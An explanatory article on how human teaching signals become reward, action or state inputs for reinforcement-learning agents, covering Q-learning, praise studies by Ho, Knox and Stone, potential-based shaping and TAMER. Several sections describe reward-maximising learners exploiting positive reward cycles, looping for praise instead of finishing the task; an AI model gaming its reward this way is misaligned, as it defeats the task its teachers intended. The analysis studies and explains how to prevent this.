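# How human teaching becomes reward, action and state inputs for a reinforcement-learning agent

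## How people teach, and what a reinforcement-learning agent can take in

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number that scores the result, and gradually shifts towards the behaviour that earns the highest total. It needs no teacher if somebody can write the scoring rule and the program can fail many times without serious consequences. Outside a game, both conditions are hard to meet. Few people could write a scoring rule for a tidy kitchen, and a robot that learns to handle plates by trial and error will break many of them.

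This is why human teachers are appealing. Najar and Chetouani (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning With Human Advice*, trace the field back to two proposals. In 1950, Alan Turing suggested that a machine might learn English the way a child does, from people who point at things and name them. Later that decade, John McCarthy described an "Advice Taker", a program meant to learn by being told.

People teach by praising, scolding, telling, showing, comparing and explaining, but a reinforcement-learning program can't use any of these directly. Before learning starts, somebody has to decide whether to treat "no, not there" as a penalty, an instruction to do something else, or a hint about what kind of place "there" is. The teacher usually knows nothing about this decision, yet it can make the same words produce quite different behaviour.

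### A dog, a garden and a house

A simulated dog has to learn its way from a garden gate to a house. The garden has four tiles: the gate, the middle of the path, the doorstep, and a flower bed beside the middle of the path. The dog can go forward, go back or step sideways. A sideways step takes it from the middle of the path into the flower bed, or from the flower bed back to the path. Entering the house ends the walk and gives a reward of 10, and every other move gives no reward.

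The program that controls the dog is the *agent*, or learner. A *state* is the description of the current situation that the agent uses to choose its next move. Here the state is only the tile, so a dog on the doorstep is in the same state in rain or sunshine. An *action* is a move the dog can make. A *policy* is the rule, which may involve chance, that the agent uses to pick an action in each state. A *reward* is the number the agent receives after an action.

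The agent tries to maximise reward over the long run. The *discount factor* γ, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much a biscuit later is worth compared with a biscuit now. With γ at 0.9, each step of delay takes a tenth off the value of a reward. Going forward is then worth 10 from the doorstep, 9 from the middle of the path and 8.1 from the gate, if the dog makes no detours afterwards. Each of these figures is an *action value*, written Q(s, a), which is the total discounted reward to expect after taking action a in state s.

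The *advantage* of an action is how much better it is than what the agent's current policy would do on average in that state. It will matter a good deal once people start giving praise. Suppose the half-trained dog goes forward or sideways with equal chance from the middle of the path, always steps back onto the path from the flowers, and always goes in from the doorstep. At the middle of the path, going forward is worth 9 and going sideways about 6.1, so the average is about 7.6 and the advantage of going forward is about +1.4. Once the dog has learned to always go forward, the value of that action is still 9, but its advantage is zero because the dog would have gone forward anyway.

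At the start the agent knows none of these values. *Q-learning*, a standard algorithm due to Watkins and Dayan, estimates them from experience. After every step from state s to a new state s′, with reward r, the agent applies this update:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum is over all actions a′ available in the new state. The term in brackets is the new estimate (the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action) minus the old one. The learning rate α, also between 0 and 1, sets how far the agent moves towards the new estimate.

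Set every value to zero, α to 0.5 and γ to 0.9, and let the dog happen to walk straight to the house. Nothing changes until the last step, when the value of going forward from the doorstep rises from 0 to 5, halfway to the 10 it has just earned. On the second walk the dog goes forward from the middle of the path and again receives nothing, but now it arrives at a doorstep whose best action has a value of 5. The update gives

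0 + 0.5 × [ 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 ] = 2.25.

Going forward from the gate gets a value of about 1 only on the third walk. The biscuit's effect on the values reaches one tile further back with each walk, even if the dog happens to go straight every time. In practice, the agent mostly takes the action with the highest value and occasionally takes a random one to explore. In *Teaching is a Process*, Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026) used Q-learning to train a simulated cleaning robot in a room of eight tiles by eight, which took 10,000 attempts.

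Other agents adjust the policy directly. In an *actor-critic* agent, the critic estimates V(s), the total reward to expect from each state, and the actor holds the policy. After each step, the agent computes an error, δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s). It then makes the action it just took more likely in that state if δ is positive, and less likely if δ is negative. If the critic's estimates are correct, the average δ for an action in a given state equals that action's advantage.

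### Three ways in

A teacher who wants to shorten those 10,000 attempts can get at this machinery in three places.

The most obvious input a teacher can provide is the reward. "Good dog" becomes a positive number and "bad dog" a negative one, and the agent either adds that number to the environment's reward or learns from it alone. The agent then treats the teacher's approval like any other reward, as something to collect over the long run.

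A teacher can also give information about which action to take. The command "Forward!" doesn't evaluate what the dog has done. It can rule out the other moves for one step, raise the action value of going forward, or alter the policy directly. Najar and Chetouani's survey distinguishes four points of entry: the reward function, the value function, the policy and the single decision. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2020), in *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, use nearly the same four for work published between 2010 and 2019. The differences matter to an engineer because a nudge to one decision affects the agent's memory only through what the agent then experiences, whereas a changed action value stays changed. But value, policy and decision all take in the same kind of information, what to do in this state, so it is reasonable to count them as one input.

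The last place where teaching can enter is the grouping of states, which people overlook more easily. The dog above ignores the weather because its designer left the weather out. If the state description included rain and sunshine, the dog would have to learn about the doorstep separately in each. A teacher who can convey that rain makes no difference halves the work, as does one who can convey that this gate is like the gate at the old house. Both teachers supply a *state association*, the information that two situations, or two pairs of situation and action, should be treated the same way. It includes no reward or recommended action, but it lets the agent apply what it has learned in one place to the other.

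Najar and Chetouani's four entry points don't cover this, since all four presuppose a state description. But *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) has a separate class of "representation-specific" feedback, which mainly improves how the system represents its inputs and only indirectly affects the reward. In *Teaching Robots New Tasks through Natural Interaction*, Chai, Cakmak and Sidner say that one of the key computational problems in learning from demonstrations is working out which parts of the state matter to the task. They often solve it by simply letting the teacher specify those parts.

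A teacher's words don't determine whether an agent should use them as a reward, action or state input. Praise is the clearest example. The computer scientists Knox and Stone had an agent build a model of how much praise its teacher would give for each action in each state, then compared eight ways of combining that model with an ordinary reward, all based on the same praise from the same teacher. In one, the agent added the predicted praise to the reward. In another, it added the predicted praise to the action value, and in a third it used the predicted praise only when choosing an action.

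### What people do when nobody restricts them

Most teachable systems accept one kind of signal, so studies of them mostly show how people cope with that signal. A group at the University of Arizona wanted to study teaching without that restriction, but no program could take free-form instruction, and people adjust quickly to a pupil that can't. In an earlier study, teachers noticed how little an early "electronic student" called Mable could handle and switched to something like programming. *Human Natural Instruction of a Simulated Electronic Student* (Kaochar, Torres Peralta and colleagues, 2011) therefore used a Wizard of Oz protocol, in which a hidden person played the machine and the teacher believed the machine was real.

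In their first pilot, six teacher-student pairs typed freely to each other in Wubble World, a simulated three-dimensional world containing blocks. The teacher had to explain what it means for something to block a line of sight, and get the student to build a wall of red blocks with a long blue one on top. In the middle of a step-by-step procedure, teachers would define a term ("this is a red block"), which is a state association; lay down a rule ("put red boxes first"), which is information about action; and give praise ("that was good"), which is a reward. Nothing marked where one kind of input ended and the next began. Teachers also switched between "block", "box" and "cube" for the same object. A human pupil doesn't notice this, but a program that takes words at face value would treat the three words as names for three kinds of object.

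The second pilot used a small physical robot called Charlie, which had to find "treasure" among coloured blocks by scanning the purple ones, then bury it by turning the right block upside down. In three of the five teacher-student pairs, the hidden student could answer with a few stock phrases such as "Yes" or "I didn't understand", and the teachers asked more questions and set small tests. In the other two pairs, the student could not answer, and the teachers reverted to the Mable style, guiding Charlie command by command and only occasionally mentioning a condition. Both groups of teachers gave more complex instructions while Charlie was getting things right and simpler ones after a mistake.

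A sample of two people is weak evidence for any claim about silent pupils, though the Mable study points the same way. If the finding is right, an agent that only listens will tend to get commands, even if it could have used many other kinds of teaching.

For the main study, the group built a graphical interface and recruited 12 teachers. The student was now the control system of a simulated drone, again played by a person. Teachers had to train it to tell cargo boats from fishing boats, take a radiation reading of each cargo boat and file a report. The interface had three modes, which let teachers demonstrate a procedure by grouping commands into a good or bad example, teach a concept by pointing at objects on a map and labelling them, or give feedback as one to three happy or frowning faces. Sessions lasted about half an hour.

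Most of the 12 teachers mixed their modes, but two taught only through demonstrated procedures, and some tried to teach with labels alone. Feedback was the least used of the three modes, and most of it came late. Kaochar and colleagues divided each session into three phases and found that 7.5% of all uses of feedback fell in the first, 30% in the second and 62.5% in the third. Demonstration was spread evenly, with about a third of its uses in each phase, and labelling was spread roughly evenly too. The printed shares for labelling add up to 110%, but the middle one, 38.81%, is almost certainly a misprint for 28.81%. Kaochar and colleagues interpret the pattern to mean that people use feedback to fine-tune behaviour they have already set up by other means.

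That may well be true, and if so it is a problem for any agent that learns from praise alone, because people would have to teach it entirely with the method they tend to use last. But the evidence is slight. The smallest number of uses that gives exactly those three percentages is 40, split 3, 12 and 25, which would be three or four per teacher. One or two people who saved their smiley faces for the end could produce much of the trend. The task also favors late praise, since a drone that has been taught nothing does little that anyone could praise. The teachers in the Charlie pilot had little experience with robots, but they were graduate students and staff of a computer science department, so they don't represent people in general.

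A later experiment found the opposite order. In *Uncovering Patterns in Humans that Teach Robots through Demonstrations and Feedback* (2024), 58 people taught a simulated robot arm three reaching tasks and could give only a limited amount of teaching. They tended to give evaluative feedback earlier than demonstrations. People may save demonstrations when they can give only a few, or seeing the arm move badly may prompt them to give feedback. The finding that feedback comes last seems to be specific to one set-up rather than true of teaching in general.

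The evidence that people interleave teaching modes is stronger. In *Challenges to decoding the intention behind natural instruction*, Torres Peralta, Kaochar and colleagues (2011) let 44 untrained people mix modes freely while teaching a simulated robot, which was again secretly controlled by a person. These teachers left instructions implicit, didn't mark where a procedure began or ended, and mixed testing, feedback and new instruction. The group also tested a first automatic interpreter on this kind of teaching and used its difficulties to illustrate how hard such teaching is to interpret. In *How Do Human Users Teach a Continual Learning Robot* (2023), 40 people taught household objects to a mobile robot over several sessions, and their teaching styles varied between users and changed with how well the robot was doing.

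Unlike the teachers in the studies above, the participants in Hilpert and colleagues' study did not interact with a learner. Instead, 34 lay people watched videos of two learners at an early, a middle and a late stage of training, and said each time how they would help. One learner was the Q-learning cleaning robot and the other was a robot arm pushing a box of medicine across a table. The 204 free-form answers contained praise, criticism, corrections and demonstrations, much as one would expect from the engineering literature. They also contained two responses that this literature tends to leave out. Some people wanted to share information, for instance by giving the robot a map of the room, which assumes that the robot can store one. Others deliberately chose to do nothing and let the robot continue learning. What people say they would do is weaker evidence than what they do, and one investigator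 did the primary coding of the answers.

### Sorting the signals

Najar and Chetouani's taxonomy first separates teaching by whether the teacher carries out the task. In a *demonstration* the teacher does, while *advice* is everything the teacher can communicate without doing so. *General advice* applies at any time ("keep off the flowers"), while *contextual advice* depends on the state in which the teacher gives it. Contextual advice about the next action is *guidance*, and guidance that names a single action is an *instruction*. Contextual advice about a past action is *feedback*, which is *evaluative* if it only grades the action and *corrective* if it also gives the right one.

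Evaluative feedback, corrections, instructions and demonstrations can be ordered by how much searching they leave to the agent. A dog that hears only "bad dog" still has to find the right action by itself. A correction tells it the right action after a mistake, an instruction tells it beforehand, and in a demonstration the teacher controls the dog's movements. These categories overlap in practice, since teachers who have only a reward button also use it to indicate what the agent should do next.

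The 2021 scheme has held up fairly well after five years. In *Human-Interactive Robot Learning*, Baraka, Idrees and colleagues find four main types of signal in the literature: demonstration, correction, evaluation and ranking. They treat ranking, in which the teacher orders several attempts from better to worse, as a separate category, whereas the 2021 scheme counted it as evaluative feedback. This is not a fully independent check, because Chetouani is an author of both papers. *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems* (2025), a survey from a different part of the field, divides feedback to agents built on language models into evaluative, corrective and guidance feedback, with ranking back under evaluation. It also adds implicit feedback, which the system gathers from what users do anyway. Baraka and colleagues treat ordinary language as a channel that can carry several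 types of signal at once, which learning from conversation depends on.

None of these schemes covers where a signal enters the agent, so the table below shows how the modes relate to the three inputs of reward, action and state. A dash means only that the route is uncommon.

| Teaching mode | As reward | As information about the choice of action | As grouping of states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise and criticism | A number added to the reward | Makes the action just taken more or less likely | – |
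| Commands and pointing | A bonus for the suggested action | Narrows or fixes the next action | "Jump when you meet a coin" treats all coins alike |
| Demonstration | The agent infers a reward that would explain the behaviour | The agent copies the action taken in each state | Differences between demonstrations show what doesn't matter |
| Correction | The corrected attempt scores above the original | Replaces the action in the earlier state | – |
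| Ranking | The agent infers a reward that fits the order | Makes the preferred behaviour more likely | – |
| Labels and analogies | A "goal reached" label can trigger a reward | What worked in one situation becomes the first thing to try in its twin | Two situations share what the agent learns |
| Explanation in ordinary language | Any of the above | Any of the above | Any of the above |

A demonstration shows an agent what to do, and it can also provide information about reward. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) defines a demonstration as behaviour that is optimal under the teacher's own internal reward function, so the demonstration is evidence about that function. The same paper defines a correction as a change that improves an attempt, so a correction provides a comparison between the original attempt and the improved one.

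Some of the suggestions Hilpert and colleagues heard from viewers do not fit in any cell. Instead of sending the robot a signal, these viewers wanted to give it a better sensor or remove some of the vases from the room.

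## Praise treated as a reward to be maximised

The simplest way to use praise is to count it as reward, say +0.5 for "good dog" and −0.5 for "bad dog". This needs no new algorithm, since Q-learning works the same way whether a reward comes from the environment or from a person pressing one of two buttons.

Psychologists took a similar approach to raising children in the 1950s and 1960s, applying principles of reward and punishment from animal experiments, according to *Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017). They had some successes, but the field eventually turned to other explanations, such as learning by observation and instruction.

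Treating praise as a reward does no harm when the lesson is a single action. A rat that gets food for pressing a lever will press it whether it treats the food as a reward to be maximised or as a sign that it chose correctly. In a task with several steps, how the learner interprets praise can determine whether it ever finishes.

### A dog that never goes in

This example uses a larger garden than before, three tiles by three, with the gate at the bottom left and the house at the top right. A path runs up the left side and along the top, and flowers fill the other four tiles. The owner praises the dog (+0.5) for each step along the path towards the house, and for coming out of the flowers. The owner scolds the dog (−0.5) for each step onto a flower tile. The dog gets a biscuit (+1) for going into the house, which ends the walk.

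Now put the dog on the last tile of the path, at the door. It can go in, collect 1 and stop. Or it can turn down through the flowers, take two scoldings, come out at the gate and walk back up the path to the door, which earns four praises. One lap is worth

−0.5 − 0.5γ + 0.5γ² + 0.5γ³ + 0.5γ⁴ + 0.5γ⁵.

With the discount factor γ at 0.95, that comes to about 0.70. The next lap starts six steps later, so it is worth 0.95⁶, or 0.735, times as much. Walking laps for ever is worth 0.70 / (1 − 0.735), or about 2.64. That is more than 1, so a dog that maximises reward never goes in.

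With a discount factor of 0.5, a lap is worth about −0.52, because the scoldings come first and the later praises are discounted more heavily. This dog goes straight into the house. The dog switches to endless laps when the discount factor is just above 0.90. A bigger biscuit could bring the far-sighted dog inside, but at a discount factor of 0.99 the endless laps are worth about 16, so the owner would have to give it sixteen biscuits at once.

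A loop like this is a *positive reward cycle*, a series of actions that returns to its starting state with a net gain in reward. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, use a stricter definition, under which the loop must also yield more reward than the behaviour the teacher wants. The two definitions differ at intermediate discount factors. At 0.85, for example, a lap still yields a small net gain, but going in yields more, so the dog goes in. Under the stricter definition, Ho and colleagues prove that a teacher whose feedback stays fixed can't teach the intended behaviour to a reward maximiser as long as the loop exists, because the maximiser ends up doing whatever yields the most reward, and by definition the loop yields more than the intended behaviour.

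### What people reward

The owner in this example is not unusually careless. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) asked 39 people recruited online to train a school of 24 dogs to go into the house by the path in this same garden. Each dog made one move from one tile, and together the 24 dogs covered every possible move. After each move, the participant set a slider that ran from a mild electric shock (−1) through scolding, doing nothing and praise to a few treats (+1).

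A dog that walked the six-step loop would have earned +1.20 on average, and 36 of the 39 people gave it a net positive total. About nine in ten said a dog would rather have two scoldings followed by four praises than nothing at all, so they didn't think that dogs live only in the moment.

Most participants fell into two large groups. One group did what the example owner does, rewarding correct moves and punishing wrong ones. The other group used *state training*, as the researchers call it, and rewarded any move onto a permitted tile, even when the dog was walking away from the house. This makes a reward loop much easier to find, since the dog can step back and forth on the path and get praise both ways. When asked beforehand what the dog should learn, 12 of the 17 state trainers mentioned the house, so most had understood the task. They may have wanted to teach "stay on the path" first and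 the destination later, or assumed that the dog could already tell path from flowers. Only one of the 39 participants gave feedback that seemed designed for a reward maximiser.

The size of the groups depends somewhat on the method. Ho and colleagues (2019) regrouped the same 39 people using a different measure of similarity and found groups of 15 and 16 instead of 17 and 17. A more serious worry was that the slider mixed words with shocks and treats, so people might have meant the words as comments and the treats as rewards. To test this, they recruited 80 more participants and gave half of them a purely physical scale (shock, tap, rub, biscuit) and the other half a purely verbal one. At least one profitable loop was created by 36 of the 40 people with the physical scale and 35 of the 40 with the verbal scale.

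Training a school of 24 dogs is an unusual way to teach because nobody sees a dog exploit the praise, so in their second experiment of 2015, Ho and colleagues had 37 people train a single dog over eight game days. The participants believed they were teaching the dog, but a script controlled it. The dog improved for five days, performed perfectly for two, and walked the six-step loop on the last day. The average total reward for the loop had dropped to +0.67, but 24 of the 37 people still gave it a net positive reward. Participants also reduced their praise for correct steps day by day, though it never came close to zero.

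People might still have stopped giving the loop a net reward if the dog had behaved well for longer. The 2019 paper tested this with 41 new participants and a dog that behaved perfectly for seven days in a row. When the dog then walked the loop, it earned +0.19 on average, statistically indistinguishable from zero. This is the best evidence that people wean a learner off praise. But an owner who uses praise to convey information would also praise less once the dog plainly knows the way. Correct steps on the path still earned about 0.43 that day, and the experiment tested only one loop.

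### Teaching a pupil that exploits the praise

The three most informative experiments in the 2019 paper replaced the script with programs that learned from their teachers. Each experiment had 180 participants, and each participant trained one learner for ten game days of at most ten steps. Participants expected a bonus that depended on how well the learner did alone afterwards.

Four of the six learners maximised reward. Two of these used Q-learning, and the other two planned with a map of the garden. In each pair, one learner began with neutral expectations of untried actions and the other with optimistic ones. The remaining two learners treated each response as evidence about which action the teacher considered right on that tile, rather than adding up rewards.

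Ho and colleagues first used simulated teachers to check that ten days were enough to learn the task. One teacher punished mistakes and gave rewards only for reaching the house by the path, and it eventually taught all six learners. Another also praised every correct step, and it did well mainly with the two learners that treated praise as evidence. So the reward maximisers could learn the task in ten days if they were taught the first way.

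Human teachers got every kind of learner to stay on the path. The two learners that treated praise as evidence also learned to go into the house, but the reward maximisers tended to turn back for more praise. Learners that were better at maximising reward generally did worse at the task. In the first of the three experiments, the planners finished it less often than the Q-learners, and the optimistic learners less often than the neutral ones. A poor maximiser sometimes walked into the house because it had not discovered that it could keep looping back for praise.

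People could have fixed the loops by praising the intermediate steps less or punishing the detours more heavily, but they did not. Ho and colleagues compared how much people praised the first three correct steps and found no sign that they cut this praise more for reward maximisers than for the other two learners. In the first experiment, the planners, which were best at exploiting praise, received about 0.05 more of it than the Q-learners on a scale from −1 to +1. Ho and colleagues did not analyse punishments in the same way, but people cannot have punished the detours enough, or the dogs would have gone in.

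The result was the same when the learner made no random exploratory moves, so that its behaviour showed exactly what it had learned. It was also the same when the dog was replaced with a four-year-old called Alex, who had to reach the bathroom along the wooden floor without stepping on the white carpet. All the participants knew they were training a cartoon, and a hundred steps gave them little time to work out what an unfamiliar learner was maximising. Parents and dog owners have years, and might notice. Still, the simulations show that a participant who had understood the problem could have solved it.

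### Payment or information

*Social is special* offers an explanation of why people persist. It distinguishes *reward feedback*, which the learner tries to get more of, from *value feedback*, which the learner treats as information about how good an action is. In Q-learning terms, reward feedback enters the update as r, while value feedback is direct information about Q(s, a). An owner who says "good dog" when the dog is on the path knows where the path leads, and is using praise to tell the dog that following it is a good action. A dog that understands the praise this way gains nothing by going round again to get more.

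Reward feedback gives the teacher a lot of extra work. Ho and colleagues (2017) describe a pigeon that gets food for each step towards a button. Stepping away from the button becomes valuable because the pigeon can then earn food by stepping towards it again. The trainer has to punish stepping away, and then any other route back to the start. Each new reward can require several punishments, and the trainer must foresee them all. With value feedback, the trainer only has to judge the step the pigeon has just taken.

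The distinction also predicts different behaviour when the teacher leaves. Suppose a father praises his daughter for sharing her toys. If she shares to get praise, she has no reason to continue when he is away. In Q-learning with a learning rate of 0.5 and nothing else to gain from the action, a value of 0.5 built up by praise falls to about 0.03 after four repetitions without praise. If she instead took the praise as information that sharing is worthwhile, she learns nothing new from his silence, and the value stays the same. She might also come to enjoy sharing for its own sake, which the paper calls *reward update* because it changes what she finds rewarding.

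This is a convincing account of what would work, but the evidence that human learners actually behave this way is weaker. Most of it comes from studies of how children imitate, and Ho and colleagues themselves call the evidence on praise and blame circumstantial. Praise also cannot be pure information. The 2019 paper concedes that a reward can probably signal "correct" only because it is already pleasant. For example, it would be hard to teach a dog that an electric shock means "correct".

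### Rewards that cancel around a loop

Programmers have run into the same problem with rewards they wrote themselves. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for making progress towards a goal, and it learned to ride in a loop, collecting the reward indefinitely. Adding rewards to guide an agent towards a goal is called *shaping*. Ng, Harada and Russell worked out which rewards can be added without changing the optimal behaviour in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999).

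Their recipe starts by assigning every state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*. It can be any number, though a sensible designer gives higher potentials to states closer to the goal. Each move from s to s′ then earns, on top of the task's own reward,

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

According to the theorem, a policy is best with these extra rewards if and only if it is best without them. Extra rewards of any other form may make a worse policy look best, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

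To see why such rewards can't make a loop worth walking, follow the dog from a state s₀ through s₁, s₂ and so on, and add up the discounted extras:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it. Every later potential cancels in the same way, so after n steps only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) remains. If the house has a potential of zero, the dog's extras add up to −Φ(s₀) when it goes in. They add up to the same amount if it walks in circles for ever, because γⁿ shrinks towards zero. The total is the same whatever the dog does, so the extras can't affect which behaviour is best.

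The table applies this to the six-step loop, with γ set to 1 for simplicity, so the extras on any loop sum to zero. The potentials are 0 for the house, −0.5 for the door, then −1, −1.5 and −2 going back along the path to the gate, and −2.5 for every flower tile.

| Step | Praise for right moves, scolding for wrong ones | Potential-based reward |
|---|---|---|
| From the door into the flowers | −0.5 | −2 |
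| To the next flower tile | −0.5 | 0 |
| Out of the flowers to the gate | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Up the path | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Up the path to the corner | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Along the path to the door | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Whole loop | +1 | 0 |

The praise is the same in both columns, so a person could keep praising every correct step, but the punishment for leaving the door differs. Four praises of 0.5 require punishments that add up to −2, which on the slider means two full electric shocks instead of two scoldings. A step back along the path must also be punished by exactly as much as the step forward was rewarded, whereas the state trainers in the experiment praised the dog again when it turned round.

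Untrained people have little reason to produce potential-based rewards, which depend only on where the dog was and where it is now, and which the teacher has to keep balanced over every possible route. Someone who says "good dog" is usually judging whether the last move was right. Ho and colleagues (2019) note that positive reward cycles are a common mistake even among people who know reinforcement learning. In robotics, according to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successful projects have relied on simpler shaping rewards that lack the guarantee.

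Fading praise is not a problem in itself. The original theorem assumed fixed potentials, but the course notes *Reward Shaping* credit Devlin and Kudenko with extending it in 2012 to potentials that change over time.

Wiewiora (2003) proved that an agent with potential-based rewards makes the same updates throughout learning as an agent that gets no shaping rewards but starts with its action values set according to the potentials. Safe shaping is thus equivalent to giving the agent a first guess at how good its situation is, which makes it close to value feedback and very different from a reward to be maximised.

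### Making the learner short-sighted

If people won't change how they praise, the designer can lower the agent's discount factor. In the worked example, the dog with a discount factor of 0.5 ignores the loop and goes in. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, found that nearly everyone who had built an agent to learn from human reward had done something like this, although nobody had remarked on the pattern. Discount factors are rarely below 0.9 when programmers write the rewards, but earlier projects with human rewards had used 0, 0.7, 0.75 and 0.9. One project used 0.99, but its agent took a step every five milliseconds, so a reward one second away was discounted to about 13% of its full value.

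Knox and Stone's explanation is that people give more praise than suits a far-sighted learner. They looked at 46 people who had trained agents in earlier studies, 27 in Tetris and 19 in a task where a car must rock back and forth between two hills to reach the top of one. For 45 of these trainers, the praise added up to more than the criticism, and for the other the two were equal. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose agents couldn't clear ten lines in a game gave more praise than criticism overall.

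Knox and Stone then tested how this affects a learner. As in their comparison of eight ways to use praise, the agent built a model of its trainer's praise, but here the model's predictions were its only reward. They first took the finished models from the 19 car trainers and let an agent learn from each one at a range of discount factors. With no discounting, all 19 agents got the worst possible score, and at a discount factor of 0.99, 18 did. Yet these agents collected more predicted praise than the short-sighted agents that reached the hilltop.

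These trainers had originally taught a completely short-sighted agent and may have adapted their praise to it. So in a second experiment, people trained a simulated robot live, with the discount factor already in place. The robot had to find water in a maze of 30 squares, which takes at least 19 moves, and the trainers had one key for reward and one for punishment. After excluding unusable sessions, Knox and Stone had 42 trainers spread over five discount factors from 0 to 1. Success fell steadily as the discount factor rose. It was significantly lower at 0.9 than at 0, but the difference between 0 and 0.7 was not statistically significant.

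The predictions learned from 35 of the 42 trainers contained at least one positive reward cycle. The same was true of half the predictions learned from trainers who had punished more than they rewarded. At each discount factor, the agents that never found the water had received the highest ratio of praise to criticism. Some trainers noticed a problem. One, working with a discount factor of 0.9, reported that the robot hardly responded to reward and that only the punishment key worked.

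A low discount factor therefore makes it workable to treat praise as reward, at least in small tasks with a clear goal. It is less reliable with state trainers. Suppose such a teacher gives +0.5 for any step onto a path tile and +1 for the house. With a discount factor of 0.5, walking back and forth on the path for ever is worth 0.5 / (1 − 0.5) = 1, the same as going in. With a higher discount factor, the dog stays outside. At zero, the dog goes in if it is at the door, but halfway along the path it has no reason to walk forwards rather than backwards, since both earn the same praise. The discount factor for this teacher therefore has to be above zero but below 0.5.

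More seriously, a short-sighted agent can't work towards a distant goal. With a discount factor of zero, a dog that gets one biscuit in the house learns to go in from the door but not what to do at the gate. At 0.7, a reward on the last move of the shortest route through Knox and Stone's maze shrinks to about a six-hundredth of its size when discounted back to the start. The teacher therefore has to comment on each move, and the agent learns a list of moves that is no use if someone blocks the usual route.

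Knox and Stone could measure this because they dealt with the loops another way, by removing the end of the task. When the robot reached the water, it went straight back to the start and carried on, with later rewards still counting. In the garden, a dog that entered the house would reappear at the gate, walk up the path for three more praises and get another biscuit. Going in would no longer mean giving up all future praise, so the dog would go in. That route averages 0.625 per step, against 0.17 for the loop through the flowers and 0.5 for a state trainer's dog that paces up and down.

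This worked well in the maze. Robots with a discount factor of 0.99 now did at least as well as short-sighted ones, and Knox and Stone could compare what successfully trained robots had learned beyond the route. They first started each robot from each of ten squares off the best route. At 0.99, 18 of 19 robots reached the water from all ten, and robots with lower discount factors got there less often. Then they blocked the best route just before the water. At 0.99, 9 of the 19 robots found another way, compared with 1 of 14 at 0.9 and none below 0.9. The far-sighted robots may have seen more of the maze during training, which would have helped them in the first test. But that would not easily explain the blocked-route result, which suggests that some of them had learned where the water was.

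The remedy requires an agent that can recalculate the value of every state many times between moves. This is easy with 30 squares but impossible in most realistic tasks, where an agent has to concentrate on states near its current one. When Knox and Stone gave the robot a planner that concentrates on nearby states, it did much worse, even with the end of the task removed. Because people praise so much, the robot valued the squares it had already visited more than the ones it knew nothing about, and it stayed near them. It rarely got close enough to the water for the trainer to praise it there.

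Another repair is to subtract a constant large enough to make every reward negative, so that a robot gets the most reward by ending the task as soon as possible. This works if the only way to end the task is to succeed. Knox and Stone rejected the idea because a robot that receives only punishment will end the task in the quickest way, even if that means failing. In one version of their maze, they added a pit closer to the start than the water, so punishing everything would send a far-sighted robot into the pit.

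They advised keeping the learner short-sighted in practical systems and leaving far-sighted learning from praise to research. With a discount factor of zero, though, the agent takes the action for which it expects the most immediate praise and no longer accumulates reward over time, so the numbers serve only to rank the actions available in each state.

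## Praise treated as a judgement on an action

If praise only ranks the actions available in a state, there is little point in calling it a reward. A designer can instead treat "good dog" as a judgement on the action the dog has just taken, which removes positive reward cycles.

A judgement on an action can still mean several things. "Good dog" might mean that the action deserves a certain number of points, that it was the right action, or that it was better than what the dog usually does. An owner who says nothing might be satisfied, annoyed or not paying attention. Four algorithms published between 2009 and 2017 make different assumptions about what praise and silence mean. Each works well with teachers who fit its assumption but goes wrong with some who don't.

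### Predicting what the teacher will say

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, introduced TAMER, short for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement. A TAMER agent ignores any reward from the environment. It keeps a prediction, Ĥ(s, a), of the feedback its trainer would give for each action in each state, and it takes the action with the highest prediction. When the trainer gives feedback h, the agent corrects the prediction for what it has just done:

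Ĥ(s, a) ← Ĥ(s, a) + α [ h − Ĥ(s, a) ]

This is the Q-learning update without the term for the value of the next state. Knox and Stone argue that an attentive trainer has already thought about where a step leads. The agent therefore only has to learn to predict the trainer's label, and doesn't have to pass the value of a biscuit back one tile at a time.

If the trainer says nothing, the agent changes nothing, because the trainer may have looked away or left satisfied. The agent also makes no random moves. A trainer who dislikes an action will keep criticising it until the agent's prediction for that action falls below its prediction for another, which it then tries. This fails if the trainer doesn't know that a better action exists.

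People also take time to react. This hardly mattered in Tetris, where the agent placed less than one piece a second. But in the task with the car between two hills, the agent chose an action about every 150 milliseconds, so it had already chosen another by the time a trainer pressed a key. Knox and Stone assumed that each key press referred to one earlier step, and they divided the credit among earlier steps according to how likely each was to be the one the trainer meant. For the car, they assumed that all reaction times between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds were equally likely.

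Suppose the trainer presses the key just as a step ends. That step began only 0.15 seconds ago, too recently to get any credit. The step before it ran from 0.30 to 0.15 seconds ago and overlaps the window by 0.1 seconds out of 0.4, so it gets 25% of the credit. The two steps before that get 37.5% each. The agent averages the descriptions of these three steps, weighted by their credit. It then predicts the feedback for that average and uses the error to correct its model, so a key press meant for one push of the accelerator changes the predictions for all three steps.

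Nine people trained Tetris agents and 19 trained the car, with one key for praise and one for criticism. They knew nothing about how the agent learned, and at least a quarter of each group couldn't program. After two practice runs, the Tetris trainers got their agents to clear about 66 lines per game by the third game. One program that learned without a teacher eventually cleared more than 586,000 lines per game, but it had learned nothing in its first 500 games. With the car, TAMER outperformed the better of two ordinary learners for five attempts, after which the two were about level. Human feedback sped up early learning in both tasks but didn't lead to high final performance. Most Tetris trainers stopped by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the agent more.

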